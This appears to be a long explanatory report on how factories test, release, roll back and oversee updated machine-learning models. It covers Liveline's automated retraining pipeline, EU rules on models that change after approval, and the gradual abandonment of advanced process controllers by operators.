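Testing the updated model on recent cases shows whether it has adapted to the change that prompted the update, and testing it on older cases shows whether it has become worse at handling them. For both tests, the data expert should use only cases that were not used in training and whose labels follow the current quality standard.

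An overall score can hide forgetting. Suppose 5% of the defective parts in the test belong to a product that customers rarely order. The update raises recall from 80% to 84% on the other products but lowers it from 80% to 40% on this one. Overall recall still rises, to 81.8%. The data expert should therefore test each product separately, and the business expert should set a minimum recall for each before anyone sees the results.

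Both models should also be tested on the same parts. Suppose the test contains 400 defective parts, of which the current model finds 320 and the update finds 336. If each model had been tested on a separate sample, chance could easily explain the difference. When the parts are the same, the data expert can count the disagreements. Suppose the update catches 40 defects that the current model misses, and misses 24 that the current model catches. If the models were equally good, the 64 disagreements would split about evenly, with each count typically within about 4 of 32, so 40 to 24 is reasonable evidence of improvement. An inspector should also look at the 24 newly missed defects, since they might all be of one dangerous kind.

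### Parallel running and limited release

In *parallel running*, which software engineers call shadow deployment, the plant runs the updated model on live inputs and records its outputs, but keeps acting on the current model. This can reveal faults that stored images don't show, such as a camera that crops the picture differently. A parallel run at Osram showed that the weld network was missing defects while the older inspection system was still in place.

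Parallel running also gives a cheap comparison of recall, because the only extra parts inspectors review are those that the live model doesn't flag. If each model flags 150 parts a day, with 130 in common, inspectors review 20 extra parts a day, which costs 40 euros. After ten days, they have labelled 200 parts flagged only by the update and 200 flagged only by the current model. The model whose group contains more defects has the higher recall. Inspectors don't need to find the defects that both models missed, because those lower both recalls by the same proportion.

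A parallel run of a controller shows what the new version would have recommended, but not how the process would have responded. A *limited release*, on one line or one shift, is the first test of that response. Engineers call this a canary deployment, or an A/B test if they split production between two versions to compare them.

A limited release reduces the damage from faults that take a fixed time to notice. If a bad update on ten lines would cost 10,000 euros before a laboratory result exposed it two days later, the same update on one line would cost about 1,000 euros. A limited release helps much less with faults that people can detect only by counting errors. One line takes ten times as long as ten lines to produce the same number of errors, so the damage is about the same by the time people detect the fault.

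### Rollback and the fallback controller

*Rollback* means returning to the previous version. *Industrial MLOps* (Rajashekarappa, Turanoglu Bekar and colleagues, 2026), a review from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, found some form of version control in all 12 of the factory designs it examined. A usable version has to include the alarm threshold, any offset and the code that prepares the data, because nobody has tested the old model with a new threshold.

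Rollback works poorly if the plant itself has changed. If the model was updated because of a new spindle motor, the previous version fits a motor that is no longer there. The plant then needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the model, which for an inspection camera could be manual inspection. At eight seconds a part, checking 10,000 parts a day would take 22 hours of work, so the shift supervisor has to know in advance where three inspectors would come from.

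For a process, it is usually a *fallback controller*, a simple conventional controller that takes over when the model is unavailable or rejected. The most common type is the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative):

correction = K₁ × current error + K₂ × sum of past errors + K₃ × rate of change of the error

If an oven is 5 degrees too cold, the first term adds heat in proportion to that gap. The second adds more heat the longer the oven stays cold, and the third reduces the heat as the temperature rises. An engineer chooses the constant for each term. The controller needs no training data, though it may need retuning when the equipment changes.

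### Seven stages at Liveline Technologies

Liveline Technologies, a Michigan company, has automated nearly all of this in automotive plants, where its system has been in use since 2023. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* describes how it works. Liveline funded the project and employs everyone who wrote the paper, and the figures come from its internal dashboards.

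Each product on each line has its own process model and control policy. An update goes through seven stages:

1. **Data.** Software collects sensor readings, removes outliers and checks whether the data are suitable for training. It rejects 8 to 12% of data packages.
2. **Process models.** It trains several neural networks of different types to predict the next 30 readings of each output from the last 120 time steps.
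3. **First backtest.** It tests them on past production runs kept out of training and keeps the best. If none is good enough, it tries again with other data. After a second failure, it gives up and the plant uses PID control.
4. **Control policies.** It trains several policies on the chosen process model.
5. **Second backtest.** It keeps the policy with the best control score. If none passes, the plant again uses PID control.
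6. **Deployment.** The new version goes to the controllers on the line, provided it beats the current one overall and meets fixed minimum standards. A PID controller keeps running alongside.
7. **Monitoring.** Every week, a program checks all the plant's models, partly with the drift tests described earlier, and starts the next cycle where needed.

The suitability check in the first stage compares an output's specification limits with the middle half of its recorded values. If the limits are 10 and 20 and the middle half runs from 14 to 22, the overlap covers 6 of the 10 units between the limits, or 0.6. The software accepts only overlaps within a set range, because a policy has to learn from good production as well as from production near the limits. People have to review the accepted range when specifications change, or the software may reject valid data without warning.

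The system manages more than 200 model pairs on 10 production lines. Each product goes through an average of 3.2 retraining cycles per quarter. Equipment or process changes trigger 68% of these cycles, and falling performance triggers the rest. Of the retrained models, 78% pass the backtests, so a product gets a new version about every five weeks and has about three failed cycles a year.

The seven stages include no parallel run, limited release or human approval. Experts weight the policies' training goals for each product before release, and engineers adjust the retraining thresholds for each plant. Operators become involved only after release, when they can override a policy. The PID controller takes over if they do, or if the policy is unavailable or recommends a setting outside the permitted range. A bad recommendation within that range takes effect unless an operator notices and overrides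 it.

Gu and colleagues report no safety incidents caused by the models. They also report that production continued when plants switched to the PID controller, both while changing models and once in an early deployment when a policy's settings went beyond what operators were comfortable with.

### How the control score ranks policies

The score in the second backtest is

score = 0.3 × reward + 0.2 × process capability − 0.5 × deviation from operators' usual settings

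The reward is zero if every output is exactly on target, and falls as outputs miss their targets or leave their limits. *Process capability* (C_pk) is the distance from the average output to the nearer specification limit, divided by three standard deviations. If a part's width averages 10.1 mm with a standard deviation of 0.05 mm, and the upper limit of 10.3 mm is the nearer one, C_pk is 0.2 / 0.15, or 1.33. The deviation is the average difference between the policy's recommended settings and those in the production records.

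Here are two invented policies:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Process capability | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Deviation | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Score without the deviation penalty | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Score with the deviation penalty | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Policy B is better on both measures of production, but the software would release Policy A because it stays closer to the usual settings.

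Gu and colleagues call the penalty an operator-trust gate, but a policy with a large deviation can still be selected if its other results are good enough. The formula also averages the differences before removing their sign, so opposite deviations cancel out. If operators keep a barrel at 200 degrees and a policy alternates between 190 and 210, its average deviation is zero. Operators would probably object to that more than to a steady 203.

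### The policies that operators overrode

The 23% rejection rate mentioned at the start comes from one plant, where Gu and colleagues switched the penalty off for six months. The rejected policies had passed the accuracy tests and met the process-capability threshold, and they were already in use when operators overrode them.

The evaluation covered only 15 policies, and 23% doesn't match a whole number of them, since three would be 20% and four would be 27%. Two policies may have been left out of the count, because three of 13 is 23%, but that is a guess. Even if the true count was three of 15, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 48%.

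More seriously, the paper gives no override rate with the penalty switched on. If operators still override 20% of policies then, the penalty achieves almost nothing, and if they override none, it works very well. The paper also doesn't report why operators intervened, or whether the process ran better or worse afterwards. The result does show that a policy can pass every technical test and still be unacceptable to operators, which is a good reason to involve them before release.

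### Operators' judgment or operators' habits

The penalty is arguably a form of operator involvement. Gu and colleagues chose the weights in the score by comparing them with operators' decisions to accept or reject policies at one plant. Usual settings can also reflect knowledge that the sensors don't record. For example, operators might avoid a certain temperature because the material sticks to the die, and a policy trained in a simulation would not account for that.

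But no operator judges the new policy before it goes live. The penalty uses past behaviour to predict what operators would accept, and it penalises departures from well-founded and pointless habits equally. For example, operators might run a barrel 10 degrees too hot because a material the plant stopped using years ago needed the extra heat. Any policy that recommends the better temperature then scores lower. If a policy that copies the habit is selected, the next production records will again show the hot setting, and the habit will look even better established.

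The records may also stop representing operators. Once a policy controls the line, many of the recorded settings come from the policy itself. The paper doesn't specify whether the software uses only runs under manual control. If it uses other runs too, the penalty will gradually come to measure how far a new policy departs from the previous one. That might help limit sudden changes, but the penalty would no longer reflect much of the operators' judgment.

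Gu and colleagues reply that a better policy is useless if operators override it. This is a strong point. If Policy B would save 100 euros a day but operators would use it only 60% of the time, it is worth 60 euros a day. If Policy A would save 70 euros and operators would use it 95% of the time, it is worth 66.50 euros, so A is the better choice for now.

The calculation is different if operators' acceptance can change. Policy B becomes the better choice once operators use it more than two thirds of the time, and a conversation or a week's trial on one line might be enough to raise their use to that level. The conversation might also reveal that the operators are right. A plant could therefore report the deviation separately instead of subtracting it from the score, and ask operators about any policy that differs greatly from current practice. Operators should also record a reason for each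 override.

### A simulated baseline

Liveline's policies improved process capability by 28 to 45% compared with a simulated uncontrolled process. To simulate it, the process model predicts what would have happened at the recorded settings.

| | Average C_pk | Change from uncontrolled | Limit violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled (simulated) | 2.63 | – | 7% |
| Tuned PID controller | 3.05 | +16% | 0% |
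| Learned policy | 3.37–3.81 | +28–45% | 0% |

For a plant that already has a PID controller, the relevant figure is the improvement over PID, which is 10 to 25%. Both the policy and PID kept the process within its limits, so the policy's advantage is less variation. That could save money, for example by letting a plant use less material per part, but Gu and colleagues don't report savings.

The comparison is described as covering "identical production runs". A plant can't repeat a run under three different controllers, so simulation presumably supplied some of the controlled results as well as the uncontrolled ones. The policies learn on the process model, and if the same model is also used to evaluate them, a policy can benefit from the model's errors. The process models predicted the direction of change correctly 78% of the time on average, so there are plenty of errors a policy could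 benefit from. Alternating weekly between PID and learned control on the real line would be more convincing.

### Releasing an update within seconds

Some processes change too quickly for anybody to approve each update. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 3D printing in which a laser melts metal to build a part layer by layer. A *digital twin*, a model kept in sync with the process by live data, predicts the temperature and depth of the melted metal, and a controller uses the predictions to set the laser's power.

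The software keeps two copies of the model. The live copy runs the process while the idle copy learns. After a drift alarm, the software collects 300 new cases and trains a small module, with about 1% as many weights as the full model, on the idle copy. It then collects 50 further cases for the release test:

1. For each case, subtract the live copy's error from the idle copy's error. A negative difference favours the update.
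2. Draw blocks of three consecutive differences at random, with repeats, to build a new series, and take its average. Using blocks preserves some of the similarity between neighbouring cases.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times to see how much the average could vary by chance.
4. Replace the live copy only if the idle copy's error is lower at the 5% significance level. Otherwise, keep training the idle copy on newer data.

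The controller acts every 35.5 milliseconds, so collecting the 300 training cases takes about 11 seconds and the 50 test cases about two. That is too fast for a person to approve each result, but a person could approve the test's rules in advance. The system can also stop and call a person after three failed attempts in a row.

In the simulation, the steel's properties gradually changed during the print. The melted metal was deeper than its upper limit 46% of the time without updates, 18% with an update at every step and no release test, and 15.5% with the tested updates. The controller was supposed to keep the melt below that limit at least 95% of the time, so even the best result was about three times the allowed 5%.

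That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the release test, because the tested updates also came in batches. Chen and colleagues isolated it in a simpler simulated system, with 30 runs per method. The test made little difference with the small module, but when they retrained the whole network, leaving out the test made the results much more erratic, and some runs broke the limits often. A release test is therefore most useful when updates are risky. Its drawback is that the outdated model stays in control during the test. For this reason, two of the methods that updated at every step without a test generally had lower errors over the whole run.

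The printing example also shows why testing only on recent cases can be inadequate. In a print without the depth limits, the detector raised a second alarm even though the steel had not changed again. Chen and colleagues explain that the nozzle keeps rising during a print, while each update uses data from a narrow range of heights. An updated model can therefore pass a test on the latest 50 cases and still perform badly a few layers later.

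### Designs that wait for people

*Towards Industry 5.0* (Fathi, Sadurski and colleagues, 2025) presents a slower design, developed with the ABB plant in Schaffhausen, Switzerland. An operator defines a task, such as predicting when a machine needs maintenance. A machine-learning engineer builds the model, and an "ecosystem manager" inspects models across production lines. Once a version is ready for the line, the software stores its code, data and settings with the operator's description of the task, and the version stays frozen. If the operator or the manager finds its performance unacceptable, the engineer develops a new version.

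The paper gives two reasons for relying on people. In predictive maintenance, labels are so scarce that a fall in measured accuracy may become visible only after a breakdown. An accurate model also doesn't necessarily make the plant more productive, and the operator is in a better position to judge whether it does. The design assumes that the feedback is accurate and in line with what production needs, but the paper reports no measurements of either. People decide when a model needs changing, but the design has no formal approval step, and nobody has the explicit job of refusing a release.

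The architecture that Faubel and colleagues proposed in 2023 includes a review before release. After the statistical tests, process experts examine which inputs the model relies on. In a paper mill, for example, a vibration analyst might see that the model gives almost no weight to a sensor that matters physically, and work with the data expert to correct it. This review could catch a model that gets the right answers on the test data for the wrong reasons. The requirements also include a screen for comparing models on the same data, support for parallel and limited releases, and a way to deploy a chosen version by hand.

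Faubel and colleagues had not yet built the full architecture they planned, and the feedback component of their general version was a prototype that didn't yet let people comment on explanations. The project produced no evidence on how often experts would reject a model that had passed the statistical tests, or how often they would be right. It would be particularly useful to know how many rejected models later proved sound, since experts can also be wrong about a process, as the engineers at the Australian sugar mill were about their flap.

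Gu and colleagues argue that managing 200 model pairs by hand is infeasible. However, approving updates takes much less work than making them. If each of the 200 pairs gets a new version every five weeks, there would be about eight updates to approve per working day across all 10 lines, which would take four hours a day at half an hour each. A company could reduce this time by reviewing only the updates that change settings substantially and letting the software release the rest.

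### How far automation has come

Most published systems are less automated than Liveline's. The Chalmers review covers 12 designs for *MLOps* (machine-learning operations), the practice of deploying, monitoring and updating models systematically. Only four had been tested in a real industrial setting, while six were detailed designs for particular kinds of plant and two were conceptual. Rajashekarappa and colleagues conclude that fully automated frameworks "remain underdeveloped".

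The designs differ in how much of the work they leave to people. Several raise an alarm when performance falls, but a person must start retraining, adjust the parameters and check the result. One schedules retraining every few months, and another retrains automatically when the manufacturing process changes. The Bi-Rex platform automatically detects drift, retrains the model and deploys the new version, but operators can also start an update themselves.

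Rajashekarappa and colleagues argue that safety, accuracy and control often require human oversight, and they don't treat full automation as the goal in every plant. They call for research on how to balance automation with oversight. Their sample is small, and they searched a single database in March 2025, so the review doesn't include Liveline's 2026 paper. They also had to judge which untested designs were ready for use.

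Interviews cited in the review suggest that many companies lack the measurements needed for automatic release. One interviewee described monitoring "at a very basic level", and companies often had no accurate measure that could trigger retraining. Operators also made physical changes to plants that invalidated a model's assumptions. An automatic release test can't account for such a change if its test data doesn't include the new conditions.

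## Legal rules for models that change after approval

If a release test misses a change in the plant, the usual result is scrap or downtime, and the company can decide how much testing to do. The EU limits that choice when a wrong output could injure a worker or a patient.

Three sets of EU rules matter here. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk. The Machinery Regulation of 2023 protects people from dangerous machines. Annex 22 is a planned addition to the rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines. In December 2026, most of what they require for changing models does not apply yet:

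| Rules | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Act: AI training for staff | In application since February 2025, relaxed in July 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk uses listed in Annex III | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk safety components of products | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| AI requirements still to be added to the Machinery Regulation | Apply by 2 August 2028 |
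| Annex 22 | Draft |

The AI Act dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (the Digital Omnibus on AI), which postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The Machinery Regulation's date has not changed, as the testing company Intertek stresses in *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*.

The staff-training duty already applies to companies that supply or use AI, including in an ordinary inspection camera. They must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but since July they have not had to guarantee any particular level of it.

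### Most factory models are not high-risk

A factory model can count as high-risk under the AI Act because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists evaluating workers as a high-risk use. A model that ranks inspectors by their error rates would probably fall under Annex III, even if the camera they work with does not.

The product route covers safety components of products that fall under certain EU product laws and need an assessment by an outside body. The Omnibus narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, performance optimisation or automation. AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies. A camera that looks for scratches and a soft sensor that estimates purity are therefore not safety components, but a model that shuts off a burner before a pressure vessel bursts is.

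Models that recommend control settings are harder to classify. A model that suggests oven settings to save gas is an optimiser, but a wrong setting might also cause a fire. If the oven has an independent temperature cut-out, the company has a good argument that the model's failure would not endanger anyone.

The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where almost none of the high-risk duties apply directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation instead. The duties described next will therefore apply directly to safety components in pressure equipment, for example, but not to those in a robot cell.

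### Duties for high-risk systems

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that sells the system, to design it so that people can oversee it while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its outputs, override it and stop it, and they must stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. Article 14 covers oversight of outputs and does not require anyone to collect operators' corrections and teach the model with them.

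Under *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, if a high-risk system continues to learn in use, the provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This is the feedback loop behind the missed scratches in the training data. Because the rule applies to systems that "continue to learn", it may not cover a plant that retrains its model by hand once a year on records the model has distorted, although the plant has the same problem. Article 15 also requires providers to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If the instructions state that a model detects 99% of pressure faults, an update that detects 98% contradicts them, even if it improves other results.

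Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the legal requirements) after every *substantial modification*, even if the same plant keeps using it. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

Recital 128 of the EU AI Act describes learning after deployment as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Monthly retraining by a data expert isn't automatic, but if it is planned, it probably doesn't require a new assessment either, because the Act defines a substantial modification as one that the initial assessment did not foresee. It is less clear how detailed the description of planned changes has to be. Nobody can list the new weights in advance, so the provider presumably has to specify the kinds of change,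 the data and the limits on performance.

If a plant makes a substantial modification on its own, it becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties. The Omnibus requires the original provider to give the plant documentation, a description of known failure modes and technical access for testing. A plant should therefore settle in the purchase contract who may retrain the model.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Much of this data has to come from the plants, because they have the labels. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. According to a 2024 summary by the law firm CMS, providers must also report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them.

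The AI Act's duties will apply to systems sold before August 2028 only after a significant change in their design. The same rule covers later units of the same type and model. It is debatable whether retraining on new production data changes the "design". The rule gives manufacturers an incentive to leave an old model unchanged, even if it has become less safe.

### Machines with learning safety functions

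The Machinery Regulation covers only some of the models on a machine, and its strictest procedure applies to safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. An outside body must assess these components, as well as such systems built into a machine.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) rules out changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, whether the machine or an operator makes them, and explicitly includes the learning phase. For example, a robot may slow down when its camera detects a person nearby, but also slow down for trolleys, so annoyed workers mark each of those slowdowns as a false alarm. If their corrections changed the live model directly, one wrong click could teach the robot to ignore a person. The manufacturer can still collect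 the corrections in a data set and use it to train and test a new version.

Manufacturers must also make sure of the following:

- The robot stays within its defined task and movement space, whatever it learns.
- People can correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.
- The machine can log each version of its safety software, with the log available for five years after the upload.
- It can record data about its safety decisions, which remain available for one year.

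The definition of a substantial modification is narrower than the AI Act's. It covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that create a hazard or increase a risk, and that require either adding guards that alter the safety controls or taking measures for stability or strength. Suppose the plant itself retrains the camera to ignore trolleys, the new version recognises crouching workers too late, and the plant has to add a fence with an interlocked gate. This could well be a substantial modification, and the plant would then take on the manufacturer's duties. Retraining that the manufacturer had planned would not be a substantial modification.

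The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term most naturally describes a model whose behaviour changes in use, which would exclude a frozen model. Intertek (2025) argues for a wider reading that includes models whose behaviour evolved during training and appears in operation. Intertek sells assessments, so it benefits from the wider reading, but its argument has some merit because a frozen network's behaviour can be just as hard to predict as that of a model that keeps learning. If Intertek is right, a manufacturer can't avoid the outside assessment by freezing the model.

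EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that manufacturers will in principle need no separate assessment under the AI Act. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises this change because AI increasingly replaces mechanical safeguards. The Omnibus does require protection consistent with the AI Act, including equivalents of Articles 14, 15 and 72. Article 43 is not among the provisions to be carried over, so the Machinery Regulation's own definition will probably still determine which updates need a new assessment.

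### Medicines and the draft Annex 22

Under good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules, unlike in product approval, the manufacturer's own quality staff approve a new version of a model. Government inspectors may later ask to see the evidence.

The consultation on Annex 22, which the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* lists as closed, ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. The consultant Sachin Bhandari reports in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* that the text was still a draft on 4 November 2026, and that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected a final version by the end of the year. Until then, AI in medicine production falls under Annex 11, the general rules on computerised systems, which were last substantially updated in 2011, according to European Pharmaceutical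 Review.

The draft covers critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only *static* models, which do not learn in use, and requires them to always give the same output for the same input. It states that dynamic models "should not be used". A manufacturer can replace one static version with another, but must evaluate the change and decide whether to retest. Adding an inspector's corrections to a live memory bank would probably count as learning in use, even though the neural network stays unchanged.

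This ban may not last. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many respondents wanted risk-based rules instead of a ban on particular technologies. The EMA scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* says the agency is reassessing the exclusion of dynamic and adaptive models.

The draft is more specific than the AI Act about the people who work with a model. An expert in the process must set the acceptance criteria before testing, and the model must do at least as well as the process it replaces. A plant therefore has to measure how many defects its human inspectors find. The model can also mark doubtful cases as "undecided" and leave them to a person.

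A company may test a model less thoroughly if an operator makes the final decision, but it must then document the operator's responsibility and monitor their training and consistency, as it would for a manual process. Depending on the risk, someone may have to review every output. Bhandari considers these requirements harder to meet than those for testing the model, because most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that people review consistently.

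One of Bhandari's own cases shows why reviewing single outputs isn't enough. A client's AI tool rated the risk of production incidents, and quality staff approved each rating. The tool was trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but a packaging site used it too. When the tool couldn't find words such as "sterile", it rated incidents low or medium, including some that should have been high. Each rating looked reasonable on its own, and the pattern became visible only when people compared several months of ratings by site.

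### Frozen versions or a plan approved in advance

The draft Annex 22 requires companies to freeze a model and approve each new version before use. Article 43 of the AI Act instead lets companies have a plan for changes approved once and then release any version that stays within that plan.

Freezing a model makes it easy to trace a mistake. If a patient finds glass in a vial, the manufacturer can identify the version that passed it and run that version again on the stored image. The test results also still describe the model in use. Someone who knows the plant's recent history reviews every change, and quality staff don't have to judge changes before anyone can describe them.

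A frozen model's error rate can rise without anyone's approval as production conditions change, especially if expensive approvals make updates rare. A plan for updates allows faster corrections and requires the company to decide what counts as an acceptable update before it is under pressure to release one.

A plan that only limits how much worse each version can be than the last may let performance decline gradually. If each version may miss 0.2 percentage points more defects than the one before, ten releases can lower recall by two points without breaking the rule. The plan should therefore compare every version with the one originally approved. The plan also covers only foreseen changes, so a new kind of defect may still need a new approval.

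Medicines law already allows something similar. Under a post-approval change management protocol, a company can agree a planned manufacturing change with the authorities in advance, along with the tests the change must pass. The protocol applies to what the medicine's marketing authorisation describes, which may not include an inspection model, but regulators evidently accept the principle of agreeing changes in advance.

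### A camera on a medicine line

Suppose a camera inspects 100,000 filled vials a week for glass particles. Inspectors recheck the vials it rejects, and their verdicts provide weekly corrections.

The AI Act's high-risk duties probably don't apply to the vial-inspection camera. The inspection does have a safety aspect, because a missed splinter can hurt a patient, but medicines law is not among the product laws that the AI Act lists. The camera also doesn't protect workers from the machine. That leaves good manufacturing practice (GMP) as the relevant set of rules. Reviewing every output instead of testing the model thoroughly isn't realistic, since it would take 222 hours a week at eight seconds a vial.

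Now a new stopper causes harmless air bubbles, and the camera rejects 500 good vials a week because it misclassifies the bubbles as glass. Rechecking and delay cost 4 euros per vial, or 2,000 euros a week.

If the plant freezes the model and releases a new version every 13 weeks, it waits 6.5 weeks on average to release a correction, plus perhaps three weeks for testing and approval. By then the bubbles have cost about 19,000 euros. The plant knew about the stopper in advance, so it could shorten the delay with an extra update.

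With weekly updates under an approved plan, the cost might be closer to 2,000 euros. The plan could look like this:

- **Permitted changes:** the model may learn new harmless appearances, but the camera, the lighting and the list of defects stay the same.
- **Data:** two inspectors must independently confirm each correction.
- **Test:** the update must find at least as many defects of every kind as the originally approved version, on vials that the data expert never uses for training.
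- **Release:** a named member of the quality staff signs, and anything outside the plan goes through full approval.

This carries a risk because the weekly corrections come only from rejected vials and can only make the camera accept more vials. The test therefore needs many vials known to contain particles.

Frequent releases also increase the chance of releasing a bad update. Suppose one update in four would make the camera worse, and the test wrongly passes 5% of those. The chance of releasing at least one bad version in a year is then 5% with four updates and 48% with 52.

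For glass in medicines, freezing the model seems the better choice. Saving some thousands of euros doesn't justify that risk, and the plant can reduce the delay by training a candidate model every week and running it alongside the frozen one. When the stopper changes, the plant already has several weeks of evidence on the candidate, and the quality staff can approve it under a test procedure they agreed on beforehand. The draft Annex 22 doesn't appear to forbid this, because every version that decides about vials is static. If the EMA allows adaptive models, weekly learning might first make sense for defects that can't hurt a patient, such as a crooked but readable label.

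## Why human involvement fades after launch

An update plan like the one for the vial camera works only if inspectors still confirm corrections carefully years after launch. The longest record of how people treat such models comes from advanced process control (APC), which refiners and petrochemical companies developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Oil & Gas Journal's *The future of advanced process control promises more benefits and sustained value* (2003) counted more than 5,000 applications in service. Engineers fit a controller's model to plant data, then leave the controller with the operators, who can usually change its limits or switch it off.

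APC operators don't label cases, however, so the record of whether people keep using and maintaining a model is only indirect evidence about whether they would keep correcting one.

### Where the failure figures come from

The best-known figures come from a handful of articles:

| Figure | Published in | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers commonly deliver only half their original value within three years | Oil & Gas Journal, 2006 | A conference paper from 2003 |
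| 25% fail within months and 40% within about three years; 25% deliver reduced benefits and 10% increased benefits | Oil & Gas Journal, 2006 | None given |
| More than half perform no better than before installation, or are gone, after 18 to 24 months | Mayo and colleagues, February 2020 | "Several articles" |
| Without regular maintenance, about 65% are off by the second or third year | Control Global, June 2020 | The 2006 article, a private communication and a consultancy's report from 2008 |

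David Shook, who wrote the 2006 article in Oil & Gas Journal, was chief technical officer of Matrikon, a company that sold software for monitoring controllers. He links each of the four paths to a level of support, and benefits increase only on the path with online monitoring, his company's product. He gives no sample, method or reference for the percentages, so nobody can check them. They look like an experienced engineer's estimate, which has some value.

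The 65% is probably the sum of Shook's 25% and 40%, but its meaning has changed. Shook gave percentages of all controllers and said the first 25% failed within months of commissioning. Fourteen years later, the 65% referred only to controllers without regular maintenance, and the failures were said to occur in the second and third years. Several seemingly independent findings may therefore be largely repetitions of one estimate.

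Matrikon's estimates are also inconsistent. In Automation World's *Advanced Process Control Finds Future Through Past*, Warren Mitchell, another of its directors, says that a model predictive controller "will degrade 10 percent per year". If the controller's value falls at the same rate, 73% is left after three years, not half. Mitchell says controllers last three to five years, or six to 12 months without proper support.

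Mipac's *Advanced Process Control failure in Mineral Processing*, a supplier's web page, cites the consultancy McKinsey as finding that in some industrial companies, fewer than 10% of installed APC systems are active or properly optimised. The figure covers only "some" companies, which could be the worst ones.

Companies that sell monitoring and maintenance have an incentive to publish high failure rates, but people who sell the controllers also admit the problem. Ford, who worked for an automation contractor, writes in *APC — Productivity Tool or Shelfware?* (2009) that a large share of controllers has fallen into disuse, but gives no number. *Revamp My Dmc?* (AIChE, 2014) is the abstract of a talk on 24 years of overhauling controllers, some of which had already been overhauled two or three times. Many controllers almost certainly decay, but the published percentages are guesses.

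### High uptime, low value

Shook's article also gives two average uptimes, 86% from a survey reported by Shell and 77% from a Solomon study of ethylene plants. Both come from a 2002 article in *Petroleum Technology Quarterly*, so they are about 25 years old. They at least come from surveys of actual plants, although Shook doesn't say how many controllers were covered or how uptime was measured.

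The uptimes seem to contradict the failure figures. If 65 of 100 controllers were permanently off, average uptime could not exceed 35%. The surveys may have left out abandoned controllers or covered companies that maintain theirs unusually well, or the failure figures may be too high.

Another possibility is that many failing controllers stay on. Oil & Gas Journal's *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* (2008), also by Matrikon staff, describes controllers that are in use but can hardly do anything because operators have tightened the limits on critical settings so far. The article proposes measuring *effective utilization*, which takes account of how many settings the controller is still free to move. If a controller is on 95% of the time but operators have fixed seven of its ten settings, a simplified version of the measure gives 0.95 × 3/10, or about 29%.

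So half the value can be lost even at 86% uptime, which is also below what users had come to expect. According to the 2003 Oil & Gas Journal article, the early developers had aimed for 70 to 80%, but users by then expected nearly 100%.

### How operators gradually disable a controller

In *Switching off*, Boder, a consultant who installs advanced process control, describes an oil refinery optimiser that operators had switched off and left off for quite a while. It coordinated several controllers on a fluidised catalytic cracker, the unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. Boder found that nearly all of these controllers had no room to move because operators had, over time, tightened most of the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures, as well as many of the limits on product quality and equipment. He calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers.

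The decline usually begins when the project team leaves. According to the 2006 article in Oil & Gas Journal, the engineers who commissioned a controller often move to new projects after little or no time working alongside the people who will support it, and their documentation is often inadequate. Ford adds that companies buy controllers as a capital investment and rarely budget for yearly upkeep. A local engineer may have to support the controller on top of many other duties, then move to another post and take the knowledge with them.

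The people at the control panel also change. Boder has met operators who were on a long break during the training, and others who normally work outside on the unit and were covering for a colleague. Some commissioning engineers miss an entire shift. Boder thinks untrained operators have a legitimate reason to switch the controller off.

After launch, the model becomes less accurate as the plant changes. A fouled heat exchanger or a different feed rate can make a controller react too strongly or too late. An operator who notices this on a night shift can't refit the model, but can tighten a limit.

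Suppose a controller is allowed to heat a distillation column to 110 degrees, and each degree above 104 is worth 100 euros a day. One night the column becomes unstable at 110, so the operator lowers the limit to 108. The column stabilizes, but the next shift doesn't raise the limit again. A month later someone lowers it to 106, and during a problem with the cooling water someone else lowers it to 104. The benefit has fallen from 600 euros a day to nothing, although the controller was never switched off.

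Operators tend to lower limits and not raise them again. They see a steadier column within the hour, but no screen shows the 200 euros a day being lost. If they raise the limit again, they risk an upset on their own shift and gain nothing personally.

Eventually, something goes wrong in one part of the controller. Boder notes that operators tend to switch off the whole controller, especially a large one, instead of isolating the fault. By then it earns so little that nobody hurries to switch it back on. Managers have little day-to-day insight into its performance, as Shook points out, and within five years the company often starts a project much like the original. This cycle is part of CRISP-DM, in which a company continues a project by starting another one.

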